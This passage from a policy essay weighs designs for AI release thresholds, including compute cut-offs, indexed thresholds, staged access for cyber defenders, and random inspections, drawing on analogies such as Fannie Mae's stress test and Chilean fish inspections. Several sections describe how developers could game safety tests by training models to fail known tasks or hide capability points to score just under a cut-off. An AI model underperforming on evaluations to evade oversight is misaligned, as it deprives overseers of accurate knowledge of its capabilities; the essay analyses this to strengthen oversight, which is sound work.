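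The cap result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI badly. What the bank learns in one period must not help predict what it will learn in the next, whereas a laboratory that finds one model good at breaking into computer systems will expect the same of its successor. Halac and Yared drop this assumption, partly because it is so restrictive, and study a government that is tempted to overspend and whose shocks persist. The bank's private information must also meet a technical condition on how likely its different values are. When that condition fails, the best rule can depend on the bank's past reports, and the simple cap loses its advantage.

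The bank in the model also shares society's goals. The cap protects the public from an overseer who gives in to temptation, but the model doesn't cover a new government that wants a different cap. Athey and colleagues expect the cap to vary with conditions that everyone can observe, and kept it at a single number only to simplify the model. Their work therefore supports a hard limit, but not necessarily one that stays the same for years.

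### Minimum standards and mandatory delays

A fixed rule can require a model to meet a minimum standard or require the developer to wait before releasing it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) argues that a minimum standard could produce the best possible outcome, while a mandatory delay could leave the public worse off than no rule. The paper is a preprint that its author calls preliminary and incomplete.

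Qi considers two companies, each developing an AI model that gets better and safer with time. Whoever releases first takes most of the market, so each company wants to release just before the other, and both release much too early. In a numerical example where the first company takes 70% of the market and quality runs from 0 to 1, competition brings the release forward to time 0.38, when quality is about 0.32. The best time for society is 2.64, when quality is about 0.93.

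A minimum standard of 0.93 fixes this completely, because neither company can get ahead of the other by releasing a worse model. Suppose the government instead requires a wait of 0.19 between submitting a model and releasing it, and the company can't change the model in the meantime. Both companies still want to release at 0.38, so they submit at 0.19, when quality is only about 0.17. The public gets the model on the same day as before, but after half as much development. Qi's measure of social welfare is 0.71 with the standard, −0.59 with no rule and −1.14 with the delay.

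The delay does harm only if the company has to freeze its model, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first depends on when a company announces its model. Qi accepts that the delay would raise quality if companies could keep improving their models during the wait. The US scheme of 2026 gives the government up to thirty days with a model before release. Qi's analysis therefore gives little reason to object to the scheme as long as developers can keep strengthening their safeguards during that time.

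A bigger problem is that Qi assumes better models do less harm. A model that is better at breaking into networks is more dangerous unless its safeguards improve as well. The result therefore supports a minimum standard for safeguards, such as requiring fewer than 5 successful break-ins in tests with safeguards switched on, but not the cut-off of 40, which measures capability. Qi also assumes that rules are enforced. He notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may work like a delay in practice, and gives the EU's late technical standards as an example. If he is right, vague wording could turn a minimum standard, the better kind of rule, into a delay, the worse kind.

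### Compute thresholds

The clearest fixed numbers in AI law are compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10<sup>26</sup>, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure from 1 January 2027. Developers of models above these thresholds have duties such as assessing risks, publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents, but crossing a threshold doesn't by itself stop a release under any of the three laws.

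Compute is a convenient quantity to put in a law because it is predictable before training begins and depends on expensive hardware that is difficult to hide. Two engineers with the same records should arrive at roughly the same figure, whereas two testing teams might get very different scores from one model. With a compute threshold, lawyers also don't have to argue about what "dangerous" means.

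A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. It would be just as good at break-ins but fall far below the Californian threshold and only just above the European one. De Mooy adds that developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, or use cheap extra training to make a finished model more capable. California's law partly deals with this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but a count of operations can't reflect improvements in efficiency.

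Compute thresholds also become too broad as spending on training grows, because a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models starts to cover ordinary ones. Qi cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that found more than thirty models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, from twelve developers. Some of those models may be no more capable than a smaller, newer model that falls below the threshold.

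De Mooy adds that danger can come from several models working together. An AI agent might call on other models, use outside tools and pass on its permissions. No single model's training compute measures what the whole system can do. A government that used compute alone to decide which models to block would therefore block some harmless ones and allow some dangerous ones.

### Legislatures change their minds too

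The next president cannot revoke a statutory threshold by executive order, but the next legislature can change it, and so can the same legislature under pressure. The EU's AI Act is a detailed law that took years to negotiate. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or lending, were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

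These were not release thresholds for the most capable models, but the episode still counts against the view that legislation makes a promise credible. Companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they had to, while those that gambled on a postponement benefited and may gamble again before December 2027. One practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late, but a company deciding whether to invest in compliance mainly cares whether the date will hold.

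The EU changed its rule by formal amendment, the way supporters of fixed thresholds want rules to change. This didn't prevent the retreat, but it made it slow and visible. The Commission published a proposal in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states had to agree to it. Critics had about eight months to object, and anyone can compare the old dates with the new. In Washington, by contrast, officials told the testing centre to stop publishing its model assessments, and the public learned of the instruction from a newspaper.

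### A public test that went stale

The more serious objection is that a fixed rule might fail even if everyone keeps to it. This happened to the US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) had to ensure that both had enough capital to survive ten years of severe stress. It spent almost a decade designing a test for this and brought it into force in 2002. Prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

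Both companies reported capital well above the test's requirement in all 24 quarters that it applied. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt part of the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* to find out what went wrong.

OFHEO estimated its model of mortgage defaults from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, even though borrowers' behaviour changed. In the older data, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, it was sixteen times as likely. At the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but about 2% did. During the crisis, defaults ran at four to five times the forecast.

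Frame and colleagues then calculated when different versions of the test would have shown that the companies needed more capital than the legal minimum to cover the risk on their main type of mortgage.

| Version of the test | First quarter above the minimum |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's original model | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed |
| Same model, updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
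| Updated model with more variables and a realistic fall in house prices | Third quarter of 2006 |

Updating the model alone would therefore have given about nine months' warning. The earliest warning would also have required a harsher scenario, and OFHEO could hardly have known in advance how far prices would fall. The test also ignored loans the companies had not yet made, though more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The old model was only one cause of the failure, but it was the easiest to fix.

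OFHEO's openness about its test seems to have made the test harder to fix. The law required a test specific enough for anyone to run, so the regulator published every equation and parameter. Any important change would have required a new public rule-making process. Frame and colleagues believe this discouraged improvements and turned the test into a compliance exercise. They also think it allowed the companies to take risks that the model measured poorly, though they don't show that the companies did so deliberately. Regulators later kept much of the modelling behind their bank stress tests secret.

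Mortgage behaviour took years to drift away from OFHEO's model, but AI tests could become outdated much faster. OFHEO could also have updated its model using decades of default records, but an AI overseer would have no comparable records. A government might fix the cut-off in law and let a laboratory update the tasks, though the law would also have to say how new tasks compare with old ones. Otherwise, someone could replace hard tasks with easy ones and change what a score of 40 means without changing the number.

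The case doesn't entirely favour flexible rules, though. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. In 2005 an initial budget provision required OFHEO's director to be replaced before the agency could receive its money. Frame and colleagues think staff would have been reluctant to make changes that might hurt the companies. A regulator that weak might have used an easier amendment procedure mainly to relax the test.

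## The case for thresholds that change over time

The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never updated the model behind its capital test, which is partly why both companies kept passing the test until they collapsed. People who favour time-varying thresholds want legislators to avoid this problem by deciding, when they write a rule, how it will later change.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to change both the number in a threshold and the quantity it measures. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on the largest AI models. Changing the number may not be enough when a threshold measures training compute, because developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A count of training operations excludes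 that computation, whatever the cut-off.

The thresholds that Bommasani and colleagues discuss determine which developers face extra scrutiny, such as disclosure duties or outside assessment. Revising one of these wrongly might burden a harmless company with paperwork, whereas revising a release threshold wrongly could allow a dangerous model to be released. Bommasani and colleagues also leave open who should revise the thresholds, which matters a great deal when the government changes.

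### How quickly a threshold can go out of date

Suppose a government rates AI models by the longest task they can complete in half of their attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. The best model today scores 10 hours, and the top score doubles every four months. If the government sets a release threshold at 80 hours, eight times today's level, a model will reach it after three doublings, or one year.

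Many rule-makings take longer than that. The EU took about eight months just to postpone some dates in its AI Act, and in that time the best model would have gone from handling 10-hour tasks to handling 40-hour tasks. If an agency started revising the threshold today and took 18 months, models could handle 226-hour tasks by the time it finished.

The government had to guess the 80-hour threshold before any model reached it, and it has only a year to find out whether it guessed well. If the danger does begin at 80 hours, the threshold should block a model that reaches it.

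Indexing the threshold to released models would avoid slow rule-making. Suppose the threshold is always twice the level of the best model already released, and a company releases a new model every three months.

| Months from now | New model (hours) | Fixed threshold | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 80 | 20 |
| 6 | 28 | 80 | 34 |
| 9 | 48 | 80 | 57 |
| 12 | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| 15 | 135 | 80 | 160 |
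| 24 | 640 | 80 | 761 |

The index stays up to date, but it doesn't block any releases if they are frequent enough. After two years the public has a model eight times as capable as the level the government once considered too dangerous, and nobody has broken the rule. If the company released a model only every six months, each would be about 2.8 times as capable as the last and the index would block it, even though the technology was improving at the same speed. Small steps do give people some time to notice problems, but the index encourages companies to release often and doesn't limit how capable the models eventually become.

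### Who could move it quietly?

A government revising a compute threshold must first decide whether to lower or raise it, and the arguments conflict. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the steady improvement of algorithms as a key challenge for these thresholds. Lowering the number as algorithms improve keeps it closer to a constant level of danger. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure tenfold. Raising the number keeps the regulator's workload manageable. A new government that wanted to relax the rule could therefore honestly claim to be updating it.

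**A dated schedule** writes a threshold's future values into the rule. In the earlier example, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, so a compute threshold that fell by two-thirds every January would keep up. A new government would find this design the hardest to change quietly, because it would have to amend the published numbers. It could still stop enforcing them or, for a capability threshold, let the testing laboratory make the tasks easier. The main weakness is that legislators have to forecast progress. Over two years, task lengths will grow 64-fold if they double every four months but only 16-fold if they double every six, so a schedule based on the wrong rate would be off by a factor of four.

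**An index** ties the threshold to the best model released or the largest training run so far, which can keep the number of regulated models steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. Its median figures imply about 48 new ones in 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover only about 15 a year.

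An index to the state of the art therefore suits rules about which models to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses one to select systems for audit, choosing those no more than a year behind the state of the art on general benchmarks. An index suits a release threshold less well, because a model doesn't become harmless when a rival releases a better one, though releasing it may then add less harm.

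Developers move an index whenever they release a model, and officials can move it by changing how they measure "best" or what they count as a release. For example, Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and an official who counted that as a release would raise the index for everyone.

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that included an index. The rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened an American export control by publishing a stronger open-weight model. The index was never really tested, because the Trump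 administration told officials not to enforce the rule, whose requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

If a technical body reviews a threshold, the threshold can be changed to reflect evidence that nobody foresaw. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold without going through the full legislative process, although the Parliament or the member states can object. The Act also creates a scientific panel that can warn the Commission about a risky model below the threshold. California's more cautious SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology advise each year on whether the law's definitions need updating, but leaves any changes to legislators.

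Whoever appoints or funds the reviewers can move the threshold quietly. A new government could fill vacancies with people who want a higher threshold, or hold no reviews and let the threshold become outdated. The White House changed no rule when it removed CAISI's director after four days. An American review body would at least need to publish its reasons for every decision, including decisions to leave the threshold unchanged.

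**Expiry unless renewed** forces legislators to reconsider the threshold, but it also lets a hostile government end the rule by doing nothing. If a federal threshold came up for renewal in 2027, either the Democratic Congress or President Trump could let it lapse without a vote to repeal it. The public would know the date in advance but might struggle to tell who was to blame. Legislators could instead make the threshold stricter if nobody renewed it. A government that wanted looser rules would then have to pass them openly.

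### Giving defenders a head start

Releasing an AI model may be less dangerous later because defenders have had time to prepare for misuse. Three papers from 2026 model this for AI systems that can find software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) found that defenders' welfare depends on the gap between their capabilities and those of attackers, not on how capable the models are overall. In their game, an AI company chooses when each side gets its new model. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only need to find the flaw and write an exploit, and they can also work backwards from a published patch.

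Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model gives each step a higher chance of success. A step with a one-in-four chance takes four weeks on average. The table applies this to a single flaw, using the paper's rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview. It leaves out attacks based on the patch.

| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
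| Both sides have Mythos | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders have Mythos, attackers have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos to everyone makes both sides faster but doubles the attackers' lead, from about 1.5 weeks to 3. Giving it only to defenders puts them ahead by about 1.5 weeks.

In the full game, with two flaws and 48 weeks, the company does best by keeping the model from attackers for 24 weeks. This lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 with an immediate public release. When Landolt and colleagues varied the uncertain success rates in a one-flaw version, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

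The case for a head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is only 12 weeks. The best window also depends on the cost of delay, for which there are no public data. Five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results and other published evidence rather than measuring them.

In these estimates, defenders succeed at their steps more often than attackers, but direct tests have given mixed results. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had models attack and repair software in five environments that had never been public. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. After a defence had stopped the first exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 follow-up tests, although these tests were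 not independent of each other. An early patch may therefore protect users less than the game assumes.

Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers can't get a comparable model elsewhere during the window. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops this assumption. Attackers might steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign one, and if they can do this faster than defenders, withholding the model gives them an advantage. A head start works only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

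μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95). A 168-day window would then work about 58% of the time. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, even a one-year window would work only 11% of the time, and making it longer would barely help.

Commey compares a defender-first window, followed by publication of the weights, with three other policies. Under the baseline assumptions, the window has the best welfare score (−1.067), followed closely by immediate publication with safeguards (−1.112), then by permanently controlled access (−1.459) and publication with minimal restrictions (−1.955). But across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards scores best most often, in 43.6% of cases, compared with 31.3% for the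 window and 18.3% for controlled access. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. Wider ranges raise controlled access's share to 32.3%, and narrower ones cut it to 7.7%.

Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, examines how hard defenders will work during the window before attackers get access. In his model, a bank repairs more flaws if it is liable for breaches, but an attacker who expects those repairs will hurry. Making the bank pay for only part of the harm can therefore be best, even when the bank has a head start. If the window is long enough, full liability is best, because the bank can do more of its work before then.

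The three papers support attaching a timetable to what happens when a model crosses a release threshold. A model above the threshold could go to approved defenders first and to the public after a set number of weeks. Qi's objection to mandatory delays has less force here, because defenders would be using the model during the wait. A new government could still weaken the rule quietly by changing the list of approved defenders. The case for a timetable is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can protect people from a new disease as quickly as a company can patch its software.

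### Can developers steer the revisions?

The main objection to revisable thresholds is that companies and politicians will keep pressing for changes. A regulator who resists all of this pressure could still be manipulated through the models that developers release. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) finds that a new model can change an honest regulator's decision even if nobody uses the model.

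In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob each choose one of four language models to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the bargaining rules that produce the fairest result. Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50 and fairness is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator switches to other rules, under which fairness falls only to 0.990. Neither player uses the new model under these rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob only 0.46.

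Shapira and colleagues made more than 50,000 comparisons of this kind, using benchmark results for 13 models in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Many releases helped one player and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model, as in the example. Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the problem worse. In bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, that share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%.

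The regulator in these games sets market rules, not release thresholds, and none of the data come from real markets. The researchers also didn't model whether developers would time their releases to exploit the effect. But like a conscientious reviewer, the regulator looks at each new model and chooses the best rule for the new situation. A regulator known to ignore such releases might discourage them, but once the model is out, ignoring it means accepting fairness of 0.976 instead of 0.990. This is the same time inconsistency that tempts an overseer to let an unsafe model through.

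Reviewing a threshold on set dates, rather than after every release, would give developers fewer opportunities to prompt a change. Legislators could also make relaxing a threshold slower than tightening it, as the US Congress once tried to do for computer exports.

### US limits on computer exports

For decades, the United States restricted exports of fast computers because foreign governments could use them to design weapons and break codes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table gives the speed above which exporters needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia.

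| Announced | President | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | Clinton | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | Clinton | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | Clinton | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | Clinton | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Clinton | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Bush | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. In 1997 Congress required the president to send it a report and wait 180 days before a rise took effect, but in 2000 it cut the wait to 60 days. Clinton announced the biggest proportional increase in his last two weeks in office, and Bush more than doubled the limit again a year later. The change of party made little difference because faster computers were becoming widely available under both administrations.

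The limit had in effect come to follow what was on the market. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office complained in 2002 that the government hadn't properly analysed how the latest increase would affect national security. Still, the government published each new limit, so anyone could see how much it had loosened the rule. Changes to an AI capability threshold would be harder to track, because a model's score depends on how it is tested.

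### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

Even an overseer with plenty of data and good forecasters can misjudge how soon a threshold will be reached. On 7 August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen from 7.8% to 7%. It allowed exceptions if inflation or financial stability became a concern. Its forecast suggested that the fall in unemployment would take about three years.

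Figures published in January 2014 already put unemployment at 7.1%. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with broader guidance about how much spare capacity the economy had, and by April the published unemployment rate was below 7%. The Bank had always said that it would consider raising interest rates once unemployment reached 7%, but wouldn't automatically raise them. It didn't raise its interest rate above 0.5% until August 2018.

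The Bank kept its literal promise, but the new guidance was harder to check because the Bank estimated spare capacity itself, whereas a separate statistics office measures unemployment. An AI overseer could likewise replace a public number with its own judgement if models reached its threshold years early. This would be harder to do if the original rule had named the next measure and the body that would calculate it.

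## The case for random checks and undisclosed tests

A developer that knows the cut-off, the tasks and the date of a test can prepare for all of them. It can train its model to fail the listed tasks, submit a version that scores just below the cut-off, and tighten security in the week the inspectors are due. It can do this whether the threshold is fixed or changes on a published schedule. Supporters of random checks and undisclosed tests want the overseer to withhold some of this information, so that developers gain less by preparing for the test than by making the model safe.

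An overseer can make a check or test unpredictable by choosing its details at random, so that nobody knows them until the draw, or by choosing them itself and keeping them secret from the developer.

| What the overseer leaves open | What a developer can no longer do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Aim just below it | Models with the same score may get different treatment |
| Test content | Train a model to fail the exact tasks | Luck affects the score |
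| Timing | Behave well only around the inspection | Inspectors must be on call, and some gaps will be long |
| Choice of model | Take care only with models it knows will face a check | Some dangerous models escape |

Random checks and undisclosed tests can have similar effects on developers, but they differ when the government changes. New officials find out what the undisclosed tests are when they take over, but nobody can know the result of a random draw before it happens.

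### A cut-off drawn by lot

Suppose a government scores models from 0 to 100 and reviews any that reaches 50. A developer whose model scores 51 can avoid review by manipulating the score down to 49. If the government instead picks the cut-off at random between 40 and 60 after the score is in, with every value equally likely, the same manipulation only lowers the chance of review from 55% to 45%.

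Whether the developer still hides points under a random cut-off depends on the cost of hiding them. Suppose a review costs the developer $10 million in delay, and hiding each point costs $1 million in engineering time and risk of discovery. With the fixed cut-off, hiding pays for any model that scores between 50 and 58. With the random one, each hidden point saves only $500,000 on average, so hiding never pays. But if hiding a point costs just $300,000, the developer hides more points under the random cut-off than under the fixed one. Every point is then worth hiding, so a developer whose model scores 60 would lower the score to 40, whereas under the fixed cut-off it would stop at 49.

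The lottery also produces errors by design. A model that scores 45 has a 25% chance of being reviewed, although the fixed rule would not have required it, and a model that scores 55 has a 25% chance of avoiding review. Missed reviews are the bigger worry for a release threshold. The government could instead draw the threshold from between 30 and 50, which would catch every model that reaches 50, but then a model scoring 40 would have a 50% chance of being reviewed. Two companies with identical scores could also be treated differently, and the one selected for review would probably challenge the decision in court.

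The government needs to draw a new secret cut-off at random for each model, because developers can soon infer a fixed one from releases. Once a model scoring 50 goes unreviewed and one scoring 55 is reviewed, every developer that hears of both knows that the cut-off lies between those scores.

### Undisclosed tasks

The laboratory in the first example of a stochastic rule drew its 100 simulated break-ins from a pool of 5,000. Suppose a developer gets hold of 1,000 of these tasks and trains its model to fail them. A model that would otherwise complete 55 of the 100 tasks would complete about 44 on average, which is still above that rule's cut-off of 40. If the developer knew which 100 tasks the laboratory would use, it could bring the score down to zero.

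But drawing tasks at random makes the score depend partly on luck. A model that can complete exactly half the pool will score from 40 to 60 in more than 95% of draws. Random tasks therefore blur the cut-off about as much as the lottery above, even if nobody intends it. The laboratory can reduce the effect by drawing a set number of easy, medium and hard tasks, or by using more tasks.

### When to inspect

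A release test happens when the developer has a model to release, so the overseer can't do much to make the timing unpredictable. Random timing matters more for duties that continue between releases, such as guarding a model's weights or keeping its safeguards working.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when an overseer should announce its visits. In its model, a company's quality shifts between high and low, and effort makes high quality more likely. The company's earnings depend on its reputation, and each inspection publicly reveals its true quality. If inspectors come every 1 January, the company has good reason to work hard in December but little in the weeks after the visit, because the next one is almost a year away. If visits are equally likely on any day, its incentive doesn't fade after an inspection. With one random visit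 a year on average, the chance of a visit in the next month is always about 8%, however recent the last one was.

A visit soon after the last one would teach the overseer very little, though. Varas and colleagues therefore find that regular reviews are best when the overseer mainly wants information and random visits are best when it mainly wants effort. If it wants both, it should leave each company alone for a set period after an inspection. It then inspects some companies as soon as the period ends, puts the rest into a pool, and picks from the pool at random. Real inspectors seem to follow a similar logic. Restaurant hygiene inspections are typically random, while American aircraft get certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

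The company in this model makes an effort because everyone will see the results. CAISI has not been publishing assessments of American models, so its visits could do little to a developer's reputation, and the agency would need some other penalty. Varas and colleagues expect that direct incentives such as fines would make companies less tempted to slacken, and so strengthen the case for scheduled reviews.

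The kind of work being inspected also matters. Suppose a company has to protect its model's weights, and neglecting this creates a 50% chance each year of a theft that ends the project. The threat of an inspection discourages neglect only if the inspection would come before the theft. If the company neglects security, a visit after exactly 12 months has a 50% chance of coming before the theft. A visit after either 6 or 18 months, with equal probability, has a 53% chance, because moving the visit six months earlier raises the chance by more than moving it six months later lowers it.

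Suppose a company is trying to invent a better safeguard, and a hard-working team has a 50% chance each year of succeeding. An idle team never finishes, so the inspector will catch it whichever of these dates is used. The overseer can skip the visit if a hard-working team has already finished, which happens in 50% of cases with the 12-month visit but only 47% with the random one. Random visits are therefore better for preventing breakdowns, while scheduled visits are better for work towards a breakthrough. The difference in these examples is only three percentage points, however, and an inspector who can overlook evidence has a further reason to space visits out, because an inspector who missed something one day would probably miss it again the next.

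### Fish markets and nursing homes

Chile bans sales of hake, a threatened fish, every September while it reproduces. In 2015 the national fisheries agency let researchers set its inspection schedule at random. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports the results. The trial covered 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move between street markets together. The researchers assigned 39 circuits to predictable visits, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9am, and 44 to visits that were hard to predict. The other 23 were outside the inspection programme. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine.

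Trained "mystery shoppers" tried to buy hake, so the results don't depend on what the inspectors noticed. The table compares inspected circuits with those that received neither inspections nor a separate information campaign aimed at shoppers.

| Type of inspection | Fresh hake on display | Any hake, including hidden or "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Down 9.2 points (not significant) | Down 6.0 points (not significant) |
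| Unpredictable | Down 24.3 points | Down 19.2 points |
| Twice a week | Down 6.3 points (not significant) | Down 7.0 points (not significant) |
| Once a week | Down 19.8 points | Down 16.2 points (weakly significant) |

Unpredictable visits worked better, though the estimates are imprecise (standard errors of seven to ten points). Visiting more often seems to have backfired. Vendors learned to hide hake in coolers, or to put it on ice and claim they had bought it before the ban. Among those still selling hake, the share offering "frozen" fish rose from 1.5% at the start of September to 71% in the last week. Hiding was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other schedule.

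*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a later version of the study, explains this with a model in which vendors learn from each visit how likely the next one is and how to avoid a fine when it comes. In the simulations, frequent visits do worse for a while but better in the long run. The model also implies that spreading visits unpredictably is best in the long run only if the agency has enough inspectors. Suppose vendors obey the ban when the chance of a visit is at least 50%, and the agency can manage a combined 60% across two markets. A 30% chance in each market deters nobody, while a 60% chance in one market deters the vendors there. CAISI, with its small budget, might face the same choice.

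Unpredictable visits also cost the agency about 10% more, because inspectors had to be on call for longer. The Chilean government later expanded the information campaign, which had been almost as cost-effective as inspections and was easier to run.

The trial is better evidence for surprise security inspections than for surprises in a release test, because fish vendors decide every market day whether to break the law, while an AI company releases only a handful of major models a year. Random timing also did nothing to close the loophole, which was that inspectors tended to accept that iced fish was legal. It would not stop an AI inspector from accepting a weak excuse either.

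*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) examines American nursing homes using records of staffing, care and patients' health. Inspectors usually arrive unannounced, but federal rules require a visit at least every 15 months, so managers can often guess when one is near. Homes made less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and patients' survival rates followed the same pattern. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that making the timing unpredictable could raise effort as much as increasing the number of inspections by 12%, with little loss of information. This estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the records, since nobody ran a trial of different schedules.

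If a law promises that inspectors will visit every AI laboratory at least once a year, a laboratory that has gone most of a year without a visit can tell that one is coming soon. Without such a promise, though, an overseer could stop visiting and blame chance. If visits were random and averaged one a year, about 14% of laboratories would go two years without one.

### Can a test be too searching?

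An overseer may also learn less by testing more. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) shows this with a model of probation, in which an overseer must accept or reject a candidate who may be good or bad, and a bad candidate can make an effort to imitate a good one. If the overseer tests too intensively, imitation becomes worth the effort, and if a bad candidate always imitates, the overseer learns nothing from the tests. This limits how much the overseer can learn each week, so a more accurate decision takes longer.

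An overseer that can commit to a policy in advance tests with the same intensity throughout probation, even when it is nearly certain whether the candidate is good or bad. An overseer that can't commit tests less intensely as its opinion changes. In both cases the evidence arrives at random times, so developers could face unpredictable results even if the policy stays the same. The comparison with AI is limited because the candidate in the model is permanently good or bad, while a developer can improve its AI system's safeguards during testing.

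### When secrecy makes companies too cautious

The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and for years it described its models only in broad terms. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017) found that such secrecy can discourage good investments as well as bad ones.

In their model, a bank knows more than the regulator about a risky asset but cares less about the harm it might do. If the regulator publishes its model, the bank buys whatever will pass, including assets it knows are harmful. If the model stays secret, the bank has to weigh the profit from passing against the cost of failing. Suppose the bank gains 10 if an asset passes. A useful asset has an 80% chance of passing and a harmful one 40%, because the regulator's model is imperfect. The table gives the bank's expected gain from buying each asset when the model is secret.

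| Cost to the bank of failing | Useful asset | Harmful asset | What the bank buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1 | Both |
| 20 | 4 | −8 | Only the useful one |
| 50 | −2 | −26 | Neither |

When failure costs 20, secrecy works well because it deters only the harmful purchase. When failure costs 50, secrecy deters both purchases. If the two kinds of asset are equally common, publishing the model would lead the bank to buy twice as many useful assets as harmful ones, so publishing would be better as long as a harmful asset costs society no more than a useful one is worth. When failure costs 5, secrecy deters neither purchase and only leads to more failed tests. Consistent with this, Leitner and Williams find that publication can be best when failing costs the bank very little, provided failures are also costly to society.

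An AI company that fears a secret test might drop a feature that defenders need, such as the ability to find software flaws, or train its model to refuse harmless requests. The overseer could reassure it by making the test easier. But Leitner and Williams show that one passing mark can't suit every company when failure would hurt some much more than others, because a mark that reassures the cautious ones lets the reckless ones take too much risk. AI companies differ in this way, since a month's delay might be a minor setback for Google but ruin a start-up that is running out of money.

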